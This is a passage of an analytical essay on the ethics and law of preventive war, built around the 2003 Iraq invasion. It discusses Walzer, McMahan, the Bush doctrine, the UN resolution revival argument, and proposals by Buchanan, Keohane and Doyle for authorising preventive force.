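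Walzer's three conditions can be applied to what he wrote, though he did not go through them one by one. The Iraqi regime was certainly hostile. Walzer thought that Israel, which was formally still at war with Iraq, might have a case for attacking Iraqi targets, and that other neighbours perhaps did too. He saw no American case, because the United States could not claim to act for neighbours who had not asked it to and whose citizens the war would endanger. As for preparation, Iraq's weapons programmes were more serious than an ordinary arms race because the Security Council had forbidden them, but Iraq was not mobilising against anyone.

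The case for war was weakest on the third condition, because there were alternatives to fighting. Walzer argued that if there was even a little time before Iraq had a nuclear weapon, the right course was to send the inspectors back. Supporters of the war worried that Iraq might meanwhile slip weapons to terrorists. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War*, three scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thought this "highly unlikely" because Saddam knew he ran a high risk of getting caught and attacked. But they agreed that nuclear arms would make him much more dangerous to the region.

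Walzer allowed one exception, the Israeli strike on the Osirak reactor in 1981. The threat was not imminent, but bombing the reactor once it was running would have endangered civilians for miles around, so Israel had to act "now or never". This goes further than the last-window test, because Israel was about to lose its chance to stop a weapons programme, and no particular attack was expected. In 2002 there was no such deadline. Inspectors had already destroyed materials in Iraq that would have been dangerous to bomb, and they could do so again.

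Walzer's alternative was far from pacifist. In The New York Review of Books in March 2003, he defended three measures against Iraq:

- an embargo on arms and weapons technology, with more room for civilian goods
- no-fly zones over about half the country, which American aircraft enforced by bombing radar and anti-aircraft sites, on average twice a week
- inspections that would go on indefinitely, with troops nearby to back them up

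In a *New York Times* column of 7 March 2003, quoted in the online discussion *Is this a reasonable alternative to war?*, Walzer proposed to avoid a big war by intensifying "the little war" already under way. The United States would extend the no-fly zones to all of Iraq, punish companies that tried to sell Iraq military equipment, and challenge France to send troops to the Gulf.

In *So, is this a just war?*, written after the invasion had begun, Walzer (2003) called the war unjust because the United States could almost certainly have disarmed Iraq by lesser means. He held that force must be timely and proportional, and that "a war fought before its time is not a just war". He did not argue that war must be a last resort, a phrase he distrusted because there is always something else to try first. He also called Saddam's side of the war unjust and hoped for a quick American victory.

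### Could containment have lasted?

By the usual measures, containment worked. In his 2006 talk *Arguing About War*, Walzer credited it with preventing both weapons development and mass murder. A former British diplomat in the audience, who had handled Iraq at the United Nations from 1998 to 2002, said that British and American officials had privately agreed. Until mid-2002, their joint reviews always concluded that Iraq was not seriously rearming. Iraq had no inspectors for almost all of that time, so the rest of the containment system seems to have been fairly robust.

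But Walzer concedes that containment did not prevent the war, and he attributes this partly to how states had divided the work. By the end the Americans were doing almost all of it. France had withdrawn early from enforcing the no-fly zones, and Walzer notes that foreign companies sold Iraq large quantities of weapons during the embargo. A state that does the work alone will be tempted by a quicker solution, and because the United States ran the system, it could also end it. He thinks that a Bush administration with more partners would still have wanted the war but could not have fought it. That is hard to know, since Britain had helped to enforce containment and still joined the invasion.

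Containment also depended on a threat of war. The inspectors returned to Iraq only because of an American threat that many opponents of the war had called reckless, and Walzer admitted this was embarrassing. The threat would work only while Saddam believed it, so somebody had to keep troops in the region and be willing to use them. In 2002 Walzer had written that if the inspections failed and the allies would not act, many people like him would "very reluctantly" end up supporting the war.

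Walzer left that possibility open because he thought Iraq had less than full sovereignty after its defeat in 1991, like a convict on parole. He thought a war to enforce the inspections would have been just in the 1990s, when Saddam was obstructing them. Such a war requires only a serious breach of the peace terms, not a sufficient threat. His position therefore permits war on Iraq in more circumstances than his three conditions do.

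Containment also harmed ordinary Iraqis. Walzer acknowledged that children were malnourished and hospitals lacked supplies, though he held Saddam's spending largely responsible. The British diplomat, who had written many of the sanctions resolutions, told Walzer that the sanctions themselves had done immense harm and that perhaps several hundred thousand people had died, a figure demographers have since disputed. He asked whether an Iraqi killed by American bombs was morally any worse off than one who had died under sanctions. Walzer answered only that he too thought containment had succeeded.

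Walzer wants a separate theory for such measures, which he calls force short of war. He would permit their preventive use against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or massacre, because they lack war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". He told one questioner that attacking Nazi Germany would have been wrong if Hitler had not yet done anything, but that force short of war might have been right. He told another that Israel would have a right to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities by force short of war, though he doubted that it could. If bombing another country's nuclear plants can count as force short of war, Walzer's theory permits much of what most people would call preventive attack. The country under attack may also see the bombing as war and respond accordingly.

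### Killing people who have done nothing wrong

Walzer objects to preventive war both for its consequences and because of the soldiers it kills. Troops in position to attack are the instruments of a present hostile intention, but a preventive attacker kills soldiers who may never have fought anyone and who are, in Walzer's words, "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". This objection also applies to limited raids, since a soldier who dies in one loses as much as a soldier who dies in an invasion.

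The philosopher Jeff McMahan took up this objection in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). He thinks Walzer identifies the right problem but is wrong about who may be attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Walzer's book the most prominent statement of traditional just war theory, which holds that people become legitimate targets by actively posing a threat. That view rules out preventive war by definition, because the targets do not yet pose a threat. McMahan instead argues that people are liable to defensive force, meaning that it does not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. A person can become liable in this way well before attacking.

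McMahan explains the difference with two imaginary cases. In the first, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has genes that give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. He has committed no offence. Locking him away for life may be permissible, but it would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide.

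In the second case, you will be completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy has worked out in his diary how he will kill you in hospital. The police don't believe you, and there is nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now without wronging him. The boy may be just as likely to kill, but the enemy has made himself responsible for the danger.

### When preparation makes someone liable

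McMahan finds liability clearest when a person has already committed an offence that makes a later attack more likely. He imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and is due to leave for military service in two days. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but the captivity and the threat to her life together can if she reasonably believes that he may kill her before he goes. An offence unrelated to the threat, such as cheating on his taxes, would not make him liable.

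A state could become liable in the same way. If Iraq had possessed WMD in 2003, McMahan argues, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire terms and creating the danger that others feared. This might have made Iraq liable to attack and given the countries at risk a right of preventive defence, although war would still have had to be necessary and proportionate. Iraq had no such weapons, and he thinks there was no good reason to believe it did. Walzer had opposed the war even though he assumed that the weapons existed.

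McMahan suggests a similar argument about 1967. Egypt's closure of the straits arguably violated Israel's rights. That alone did not justify a war, but combined with the threat of a later Egyptian assault, it may have made Egypt liable to attack. This seems a firmer basis than Walzer's claim about Nasser's goals because it starts from something Egypt had plainly done, though it still requires a real threat of attack.

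Planning can also make someone liable, as it does the enemy with the diary, and many legal systems already punish conspiracy. Between states, the equivalent would be reliable intelligence that one state is planning a surprise attack the victim could not resist once it came. McMahan offers Osirak as an approximate example. An official Iraqi newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". But he admits that Israel had no particular attack to fear, and having a reactor is very different from planning an attack. He also treats it as important that the raid caused no casualties, but other accounts say it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

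McMahan's most controversial claim is that intention alone can make someone liable to attack. Suppose your enemy has decided to kill you once you are paralysed, and tells you so, but has made no plans. McMahan thinks he is already liable, because his decision has greatly increased your risk of being murdered. The law, by contrast, requires an act. In practice the claim would rarely matter, since nobody can read other people's minds. Governments' intentions are even harder to discern, because governments consist of many people with conflicting aims. To test how well people predict what states will do, McMahan suggests checking how many of the predictions in last month's newspapers came true.

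### Soldiers who have not been mobilised

The problem would remain even if intelligence showed with certainty that a government was planning an unjust war. The planners would be liable, but they are seldom feasible targets, and McMahan worries that killing political leaders would weaken a useful convention against assassination. Most of the people killed in a preventive war would be ordinary soldiers who may know nothing of the plan.

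McMahan considers several ways in which these soldiers might be liable. One is that they would obey an order to fight an unjust war. He rejects this because nearly all soldiers would obey, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most civilians would also hurt people if someone in authority ordered them to. A more plausible ground is that volunteers, by enlisting, committed themselves in advance to taking part. Once their government starts to plan an unjust war, that earlier choice contributes to the threat. Conscripts bear much less responsibility, so force against them has to meet a much stricter test of proportionality. Soldiers who will have left the army before the planned attack bear no responsibility.

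A defender of preventive war could object that this argument would also apply to conscripts massed at a border, who may know just as little of what their leaders intend. Few people think that a country under threat must spare them. Conscripts who advance on a neighbour are at least taking part in the threat, which partly answers the objection. But if liability depends on responsibility, ignorance must reduce their liability too, and McMahan's argument then makes ordinary defence harder to justify as well.

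His argument is strongest against invasions. A strike on an empty building raises few questions about liability, though it may still be unnecessary or start a larger war.

### What justification remains

If the people under attack are not liable, an attacker can only argue that the need to prevent a disaster outweighs their right not to be killed. This is the argument for locking up the boy, except that it now has to justify killing. McMahan requires that the consequences of not going to war be disastrous "when considered impartially", so an attacker cannot count only its own citizens. It must also take into account the chance that the feared attack would never have come and the encouragement its war gives to others. He concludes that a preventive war could meet this burden, but only very rarely.

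Much of the Iraqi army in 2003 consisted of conscripts, few of whom would have had any say over the weapons even if Iraq had possessed them. An invader who accepted McMahan's argument would have needed strong evidence of a coming catastrophe before killing these conscripts, and a reason why the inspectors then working in Iraq could not prevent it.

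## The Bush doctrine and the case for invading Iraq

In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the United States could no longer safely wait until an attack was visibly on its way. People soon called this position the Bush doctrine, and it became a central part of the political case for invading Iraq. The legal case relied instead on resolutions that the Security Council had passed about Iraq since 1990.

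### From West Point to official policy

In *Graduation Speech at West Point*, Bush (2002) told graduating cadets at the US Army's academy on 1 June 2002 that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had cost less than a single tank. He said that deterrence, the promise of massive retaliation, "means nothing" against terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend. Containment would not work either once "unbalanced dictators" could put WMD on missiles or secretly give them to terrorists. He said both strategies still applied in some cases but warned, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

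Bush did not mention Iraq in the speech. A senior aide summed it up in one word, "Preemption", which the president had never used before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech*.

In September the administration turned the speech into policy. The fullest statement of that policy is the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, chapter V of the new National Security Strategy. Much of the chapter covers milder measures, such as export controls, missile defence and a fund of up to $20 billion to stop the spread of weapons. Its argument for striking first is roughly as follows.

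1. Threats of retaliation are less likely to deter the leaders of rogue states than they were to deter the Soviet Union, and they will not deter terrorists who want to die.
2. These enemies are seeking WMD, which they can hide, deliver covertly and use without warning.
3. The United States therefore cannot count on seeing armies mobilise before an attack.
4. An attack with such weapons could kill far more people than died on 11 September.
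5. The greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing. The United States should therefore be ready to act even if it does not know when or where the enemy will attack.

### A preventive doctrine under a preemptive name

The White House started from the orthodox view that a state may defend itself against forces that present an imminent danger of attack, then wrote that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat" to present-day enemies. It showed how far it meant to go most clearly when it wrote of stopping rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" WMD. A state that cannot yet threaten anyone is not about to attack, so using force against it at that stage is preventive, although the White House promised to "act preemptively".

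Within months, O'Hanlon, Rice and Steinberg (2002) pointed out in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that the administration had stretched the accepted idea of preemption to cover preventive war, which was much less accepted. They are the Brookings scholars who thought Saddam unlikely to arm terrorists, and Rice here is Susan Rice, not Bush's adviser Condoleezza Rice.

The phrase about not knowing the "time and place" of an attack understates the change, because with Iraq the doubt was about whether any attack would ever come. A government might learn that a terrorist cell is about to strike without learning which city it has chosen, and most people would let the government act in that case.

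State Department lawyers Taft and Buchwald (2003) put the doctrine more cautiously in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*. They wrote that a state may not use force merely because a rival might one day acquire "an ability and desire to attack it", but they also endorsed the administration's looser reading of imminence. It is hard to reconcile both positions with a policy of stopping states before they can threaten anyone.

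### Could Saddam Hussein be deterred?

Few people objected to applying the doctrine to known terrorist groups. O'Hanlon and colleagues thought that such groups' past attacks and declared aims could substitute for evidence that an attack was imminent. A head of state is different because he has a capital, an army and usually a strong wish to stay alive. Political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, who opposed the war, thought the dispute depended on this difference. In Prospect's *An unnecessary war* (2003), they described the claim that Saddam was too reckless to be deterred as the "trump card" of the war's supporters.

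The administration had some evidence for the claim. Saddam had invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. He had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and against Kurdish civilians in Iraq, killing nearly 5,000 Kurds in 1988. The White House concluded that rulers like him gamble with their people's lives and treat WMD as "weapons of choice", whereas the Soviet Union had kept them as a last resort.

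The same record also supports the opposite conclusion. Neither the Kurds nor Iran could retaliate as the United States could. In the 1991 war Saddam had chemical weapons and was losing, but he fired only conventional warheads at Israel and did not use gas on the American-led armies. O'Hanlon and colleagues noted that before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Washington had been unclear about whether it would defend the country. After 1991 it was clear, and Saddam did not attack an American ally in the region again. They judged that he was difficult to deter but could be deterred. Mearsheimer and Walt (2003), in *Keeping Saddam Hussein in a Box*, likewise argued that containment had worked and could continue to work.

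Condoleezza Rice had taken much the same view before she joined the administration. In a 2000 article, which O'Hanlon and colleagues quote, she wrote that rogue states would find any WMD they acquired "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". The attacks of 2001 may understandably have made officials less willing to rely on deterrence, but they were not evidence about Saddam.

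Some officials, including Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage, argued that Iraq's drive to possess WMD brought about "the inevitability that they will be used against us or our interests". Record (2003), a defence analyst, objected that this infers an intention to attack from the mere possession of weapons. He added that the administration did not reason this way about North Korea, whose leader was if anything less predictable. O'Hanlon and colleagues thought North Korea might have had one or two nuclear weapons for a decade without going on the offensive.

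The findings of American intelligence agencies also suggested that deterrence was working for the moment. *Key Judgments* (2002), from that October's National Intelligence Estimate, reports that Iraq seemed to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger cause for war. But the agencies thought Saddam would probably become much less constrained if he concluded he could no longer prevent an American-led attack.

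George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, denied that any of this contradicted the president. In *Statement by DCI George Tenet, October 8, 2002*, Tenet (2002) agreed that the chance of Saddam starting an attack with WMD was low "at this moment", but said the likelihood of his using them "for blackmail, deterrence, or otherwise" would grow with his arsenal. His reply is coherent, but it defends a preventive war. It also groups together very different dangers, since a ruler who keeps a weapon to deter an invasion may never fire it.

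The risk of blackmail was probably the administration's best argument about Iraq. The White House feared that a rogue state with WMD could stop the United States from resisting its aggression. O'Hanlon and colleagues accepted a version of this. They thought a nuclear-armed Saddam might attack the Kurds or seize oil fields on the Kuwaiti border because he believed America would no longer dare to overthrow him. The argument depends on Saddam being calculating rather than reckless, and a calculating ruler is easier to deter from a suicidal attack. It is therefore a good reason to keep nuclear weapons out of his hands, by inspections if they would work, but a weaker reason to think he would use them unprovoked.

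### Hidden weapons

The White House was right that a chemical or biological weapon is easier to hide than an army. It also promised better intelligence, but a government's estimate of an enemy's weapons is less reliable when those weapons are easier to hide, and the estimate for Iraq proved badly wrong.

Hidden weapons are also hard to destroy from the air. O'Hanlon and colleagues thought the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 achieved limited results, and they saw the same difficulty with any "basement bomb" that North Korea might build in secret. A government that doesn't know where the weapons are may conclude that it must occupy the country to find them. The doctrine never distinguished between removing dangerous weapons and removing a dangerous regime. O'Hanlon and colleagues warned that an attempt to overthrow a government might provoke it to use the weapons the attacker feared.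 They also thought that announcing the doctrine gave other states a reason to hide their weapons better.

### Greater harm, less certainty

The last step in the White House's argument contains some sound reasoning. Suppose a war would kill *C* people and would prevent an attack that otherwise has probability *p* of happening and would kill *H* people. If only lives matter, the war is worth fighting when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the war would kill 100,000 people and the attack 200,000, the attack has to be more than 50 per cent likely. If the attack would kill a million, anything over 10 per cent is enough. Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly went further and wanted to treat even a one per cent chance as a certainty.

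A war may not remove the risk. If *q* is the probability that the enemy uses its weapons despite the war, or because of it, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*H* > *C*. If an invasion has a 5 per cent chance of provoking their use, *p* must now be more than 15 per cent in the case of the million deaths. If inspections could bring *p* down to 3 per cent, the invasion would make an attack more likely and kill 100,000 people as well. These figures are invented, but American intelligence agencies did think an invasion would make Saddam more willing to use his weapons. The White House emphasised the risk of inaction, but the calculation also depends on the risks and harm of invading.

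The administration's lawyers carried the reasoning into law. The Justice Department's *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002), a memorandum of 23 October signed by Jay Bybee, replaces Webster's test with a list of factors:

- how probable an attack is
- whether it is likely to become more probable, so that a chance to stop it may be closing
- whether diplomacy is a practical alternative
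- how much harm the attack could do

Bybee thought the president could find a high probability that Saddam would use WMD again. But he added that even if the probability of an attack on the United States were "relatively low", the scale of the harm, a limited window of opportunity and a growing threat could together justify war. This argument goes well beyond Luban's exception for rogue states, which still required an attack to be highly probable.

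Bybee himself disclosed some of the memorandum's weak points. His test gave considerable weight to whether the opportunity to act was closing, but he did not have the information to say whether it was. He also granted that nuclear weapons had not erased "any requirement of temporality", since other states had condemned Israel's raid on Osirak. He argued that an Iraqi attack had become more "imminent" since that 1981 raid because Iraq had used chemical weapons and invaded Kuwait. Those facts bear on how dangerous Iraq was, but they do not show that an attack was any closer. Five of the six precedents he discussed were American, so they are weak evidence of what other states accept.

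Other states could use the doctrine too. India had come close to attacking Pakistan in the spring of 2002 over terrorism in Kashmir. O'Hanlon and colleagues report that Jaswant Singh, an Indian minister, then welcomed the new American emphasis on preemption. They did not think any country would go to war merely because the United States had supplied a justification, but they thought a country already leaning towards war might find it useful. The White House wrote that nations should not use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but it gave no test for telling preemption from aggression beyond saying that its own reasons would be clear and its cause just.

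### The comparison with humanitarian intervention

After Bush had left office, Delahunty and Yoo (2009) defended the doctrine in *The "Bush Doctrine"*, arguing that preventive war belongs among a president's options. Both men had worked in the Justice Department office that produced Bybee's memorandum. Their main comparison is with Kosovo, where NATO fought Serbia in 1999 to protect ethnic Albanians from grave abuses. NATO had no Security Council authorisation and was not acting in self-defence.

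Delahunty and Yoo see the same structure in humanitarian intervention and preventive war. In both, states use force to protect civilians from unlawful violence on a very large scale. The target state has done something wrong, either by attacking its own people or by endangering foreigners, for example by acquiring WMD for aggressive purposes or sheltering terrorists who would use them. Critics also object that both kinds of war set a dangerous precedent and give cover to states that want conquest. Many who raise these objections to preventive war are prepared to overlook them in a case like Kosovo.

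They also criticize the alternative, the UN Charter, which in their view aims to reduce violence between states to zero, even where some force now would prevent more killing later. States cannot rely on the Security Council to make exceptions, because its permanent members have vetoes. If every war needs the Council's approval, Russia or China can forbid a war that most other states think justified.

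This is fairly strong as an argument about consistency. Anyone who rejects preventive war solely because others might copy or abuse it should have the same worry about Kosovo.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Humanitarian interventions usually respond to killing or expulsions that have already begun, so investigators can interview refugees and find graves, whereas a preventive war responds to a forecast. A closer humanitarian parallel to preventive war would be invading a country because its government might commit genocide in five years, which few supporters of the Kosovo war would accept. Delahunty and Yoo could reply that imposing a serious risk on others is already a wrong, much as McMahan thinks Iraq might have made itself liable by keeping forbidden weapons. But that reply works only if the risk is real, and outsiders would again have to rely on the attacker's claim that it is.

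Another difference, according to the two authors, is that a state fighting a preventive war protects its own people. They think this explains why states are readier to fight preventive wars than humanitarian ones, and they see nothing wrong with an American war that aims chiefly to protect Americans. The aim is not wrong, but people who fear for their own safety tend to overestimate threats, so the difference seems a reason to ask for better evidence before a preventive war.

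The strategist Colin Gray defends preventive war more cautiously, concluding that it has a place in American strategy but that the country should use it only very occasionally.

### The legal case from the resolutions

When they invaded Iraq in March 2003, the United States and Britain told the Security Council that its own resolutions permitted the invasion. Lawyers call this the revival argument.

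1. In November 1990, in Resolution 678, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
2. In April 1991, in Resolution 687, it set the terms of a ceasefire, which included Iraqi disarmament. The terms suspended the permission to use force but did not cancel it.
3. A "material breach" of the terms, meaning a sufficiently serious one, removes the basis of the ceasefire and revives the permission.
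4. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. It added that false declarations and failures to cooperate would be a further breach.
5. Iraq did not take the opportunity, so states could use force under Resolution 678 again.

This argument is about enforcing the ceasefire terms of an earlier war, so it does not require an attack, imminent or otherwise.

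It had some precedent. The United States and its allies had bombed Iraq on this basis in January 1993, when the UN secretary-general said they had a mandate from the Council. Taft and Buchwald note that France, which opposed the 2003 war, took part in those strikes. But a few days of bombing needs much less justification than an invasion.

Opponents replied that the Security Council had not agreed in 2002 to a war. The American Society of International Law's *Armed Force in Iraq* points out that Resolution 1441 contained no new authorisation and that Russia, France and China had all said they understood it to permit no automatic use of force. The text required the Council to meet and "consider" the situation if Iraq failed to comply. France and Russia had tried and failed to require a further Council decision, which American officials took as proof that the United States had conceded only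 a discussion.

### The Attorney General's advice

Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, examined these arguments in a secret note to the prime minister, Tony Blair, *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March* (2003). He first considered self-defence. He accepted that a state may respond to an imminent attack, and that what counts as imminent may vary where the danger comes from terrorists or nuclear weapons, but he insisted on some degree of imminence. He knew that the United States was arguing for a broad right to preempt future danger, and he understood this to mean more than a proportionate response to an imminent attack. He did not believe that such a doctrine "exists or is recognised in international law".

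This left the Security Council resolutions as the remaining legal basis for war. Goldsmith accepted the revival argument in principle but disagreed with Washington about who decides whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire. American officials held that any state could judge this for itself. Goldsmith thought only the Council could, and he knew of no other government that shared the American view.

He concluded that the "safest legal course" was to get another resolution. Without one, there was still a "reasonable case" for war, by which he meant an arguable one that a court might well reject. Even this case needed "hard evidence" that Iraq was not cooperating, and he told Blair to consider the inspectors' latest reports extremely carefully. He also warned that regime change could not be the objective. Removing Saddam would be lawful only if it was a necessary and proportionate way of disarming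 Iraq.

Goldsmith became more confident within a week. According to *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, a section of the official British inquiry into the war, he decided on 13 March that the "better view" was that force was lawful without another resolution. On 17 March, Goldsmith (2003) told Parliament that authority to use force "exists from the combined effect" of the three resolutions.

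### Why Iraq is an awkward legal precedent

John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave the official reasons for war in his *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative*. The letter relies almost entirely on the revival argument, though one sentence near the end calls the operations "necessary steps to defend the United States" and the wider world against Iraq. It does not cite Article 51 or mention preemption. Britain's *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (Greenstock, 2003) made no claim of self-defence. Australia's letter, according to the United Nations summary, gave the same aim of enforcing Iraq's disarmament.

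Under customary law, as the International Court of Justice reasoned in the Nicaragua case, a state's justification for using force matters as well as the force itself. The invading governments told the Security Council that it had already authorized them to use force. Even if they were wrong, they were not asking other states to accept preventive war, and a state that wanted to attack a country without a ceasefire like Iraq's could not rely on the same resolutions.

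The American position was broader than the letter suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* records that Bush also told Congress the United States could use force under its inherent right of self-defence. Bybee had treated self-defence as an independent ground for war. Negroponte may have left it in the background because he expected other governments to reject it, or he may have led with his best argument, as lawyers tend to do. O'Hanlon and colleagues had observed in 2002 that the resolutions on Iraq made a wider doctrine unnecessary.

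The failure to find WMD stockpiles removes the main danger that the preventive war was supposed to avert. But the revival argument could still hold, at least in theory, because Iraq could breach the ceasefire by obstructing inspectors or giving a false account of its past programmes even if it had no weapons left.

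## The case for preventive force under outside authorisation

In March 2003 the American and British governments decided for themselves that Iraq had missed its final opportunity to comply. Some writers who condemned the invasion still thought preventive force could be right in rare cases. They objected to letting a government judge its own case and looked for someone else to judge it.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a detailed procedure for authorising preventive force. They consider the basic human rights of everyone a war would affect, including people in the country under attack. They assume that force is sometimes permissible to stop massive violations of those rights, and they see no reason in principle why it must always wait until the violations have begun. But because forecasts are often wrong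 and governments sometimes lie about them, Buchanan and Keohane would allow preventive war only by states that have agreed to be held accountable for their claims.

### Buchanan and Keohane's procedure

The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It accepts in advance that an impartial body will review its conduct after the war.
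2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council. As the political scientist Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, summarises the test, it must show that someone is planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. It must also meet the usual conditions for a just war, such as proportionality.
3. If the Council approves, the state may act.
4. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state may take it to a coalition of reasonably democratic states, which has its own rules for evidence beforehand and review afterwards.
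5. After the war, the impartial body reports on whether each side's claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
6. Penalties fall on the attackers or on the states that opposed them, depending on the report.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state that fought an unjustified war would owe compensation. If it was occupying the country, it would still have to keep order and provide food and medical care, but it would lose most of its power to make decisions there. A strong state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggest that it put assets in escrow before the war. The United States and Iran used an escrow arrangement in 1981 to settle their hostage crisis.

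If the review finds that the war was justified, states that stayed out may have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace. This gives a government a reason to take the evidence seriously before voting no.

Article 51 already requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report to the Council, but the state writes its own report and faces no consequences if the report is bad. A permanent member could also veto any criticism of itself. Buchanan and Keohane would have the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so that nine of the fifteen members could pass them and no member could veto them.

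The penalties would probably work better against bluffing than against honest mistakes. Suppose a false claim would cost a government $100 billion. If the government privately thinks its claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, its expected penalty for going to war is $70 billion, which may deter it. If it is 95 per cent sure, the expected penalty is only $5 billion. That will hardly deter a government that is sincere, confident and wrong, so its mistake has to be found at the hearing before the war.

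### Doyle's four standards

Michael Doyle, a political scientist who had worked for Kofi Annan at the United Nations, published his own proposal in *Striking First* (2008), a book that shares its title with Betts's essay. He finds Webster's test too strict and the Bush doctrine too loose. The Security Council may lawfully authorise preventive force, but in his view it has no agreed standards for deciding when it should. He offers four:

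- lethality, or how much loss of life to expect if nobody removes the threat
- likelihood, which depends on the other side's threats and past conduct as well as its power and type of government
- legitimacy, which covers whether the response is proportionate and necessary, and whether the state has deliberated properly
- legality, which covers both the target's breaches of law and how far the response stays within it

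According to Banta, Doyle treats the standards as "multiplicative", so a high score on one can partly make up for a low score on another. Taken literally, this would let a terrible but improbable attack justify as much force as a smaller, likelier one. Bybee reasoned the same way in his memorandum on Iraq. Unlike Bybee, Doyle gives weight to legality and to the mildness of the response. At a 2008 event on *Striking First*, he defended the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as justified prevention but said an invasion would not have been.

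### What happens when the Council refuses

The United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which advised Annan in 2004, defended Article 51 but accepted preventive force if the Security Council authorised it. It thought the Council could authorise force against a threat in the "more distant future", and might need to act earlier than it had in the past. The panel rejected unilateral preventive force because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It said a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Council. If the Council refused, the panel argued, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and the state could ask again later.

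It also wanted the Council to consider five things before authorising force: whether the threat is serious enough, whether the main purpose is to avert it, whether other measures would fail, whether the force is the minimum necessary, and whether acting is likely to have worse consequences than not acting. Doyle's standards cover much of the same ground. The three proposals differ most over what a state may do after being refused authorisation, as one of Doyle's examples shows.

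Suppose a terrorist group has publicly vowed to harm the United States and has already attacked American embassies. Reliable intelligence shows that it has bought a nuclear weapon, and the country where it is based will not arrest anyone. Under all three proposals, the American president should take the evidence to the Council. Suppose one permanent member then vetoes action for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

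The panel would have the United States try other measures and return to the Council. Buchanan and Keohane would let it appeal to the coalition of democracies, but it would face penalties if its claims proved false. Doyle would let the president ask Congress for a declaration of war and, after a last attempt at diplomacy, order a strike designed to spare noncombatants. Two commissions, one national and one appointed by the Council, would then investigate. Doyle hopes the prospect of their reports would make a president more careful, but the United States would still have decided for itself that the veto was illegitimate.

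Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, criticised this last step at the same event. He had spent three days in talks with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il in 2000, and thought a clever lawyer could have used those talks to meet all four standards and justify an attack on the day Koh left. Koh preferred a flat ban. In his view, a leader who felt compelled to break it could plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to save a bus full of children. Doyle answered that he would rather have a president argue the case before Congress and the Council in advance than decide alone and explain later.

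Doyle's and Koh's positions are closer than they sound. Doyle described his standards as a guide to "how to break the law" after much deliberation, and Koh also expected leaders to break it in an extreme case. But Koh worries that leaders who have a list of standards will more easily persuade themselves that they have met them.

### Iraq in early 2003

The American case for invading Iraq would not have passed the first step of Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, because the Bush administration had made no contract to let an impartial body judge the war and impose penalties.

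If the United States had signed such a contract, its case would have failed next at the Security Council. It presented evidence there, but the inspectors working in Iraq had found no stockpiles, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a further resolution when they could not get the votes. They could then have appealed to the coalition of democracies, where the outcome is harder to predict. Britain, Spain and Australia supported the war, while France and Germany opposed it. How strict a test the appeal sets depends on the coalition's rules for membership. A coalition that needed broad agreement would probably have asked for more inspections, but one whose members the United States could choose might have approved the war.

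Banta notes that Buchanan and Doyle both consider the 2003 Iraq war unjustified, because the evidence of weapons was weak and the United States had other interests in Iraq and could not be held to account afterwards. Doyle also thinks the war was unnecessary because sanctions were working.

The order in which the president sought permission also mattered, because an outside body has more influence over a government that still needs something from it. Koh pointed out that before the 1991 war the first President Bush went to the Security Council and then asked Congress to support the Council's resolution. In 2002 his son went to Congress first, and after that he had little reason to bargain with France.

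A review after the invasion would have found no stockpiles. Buchanan and Keohane wrote that, nine months into the war, the administration had arguably not shown that the weapons had existed or that there had been good reason to believe they did. They expected this failure to make the next warning harder to believe, even if it was true, and thought it strengthened the case for their procedure.

### Vetoes and delay

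The panel's claim that a refusal leaves time for other measures holds for most distant threats, but it fails when the chance to stop a threat will disappear long before the attack. The weapons store in the opening section is such a case, because the terrorists may move the bombs tomorrow even if they will not use them for a year. The panel could accept this and still think that a rule with an exception for such cases would do more harm than a rule without one, since almost every government that wants a war says it must act now or lose its chance.

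Letting states bypass the veto also has drawbacks. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse that shuts the Council down when great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition of democracies could approve a war just when Russia or China objected most strongly. Banta cites critics who add that the coalition would give some states special rights over others. Buchanan and Keohane themselves became sceptical of such a coalition in later work on intervention.

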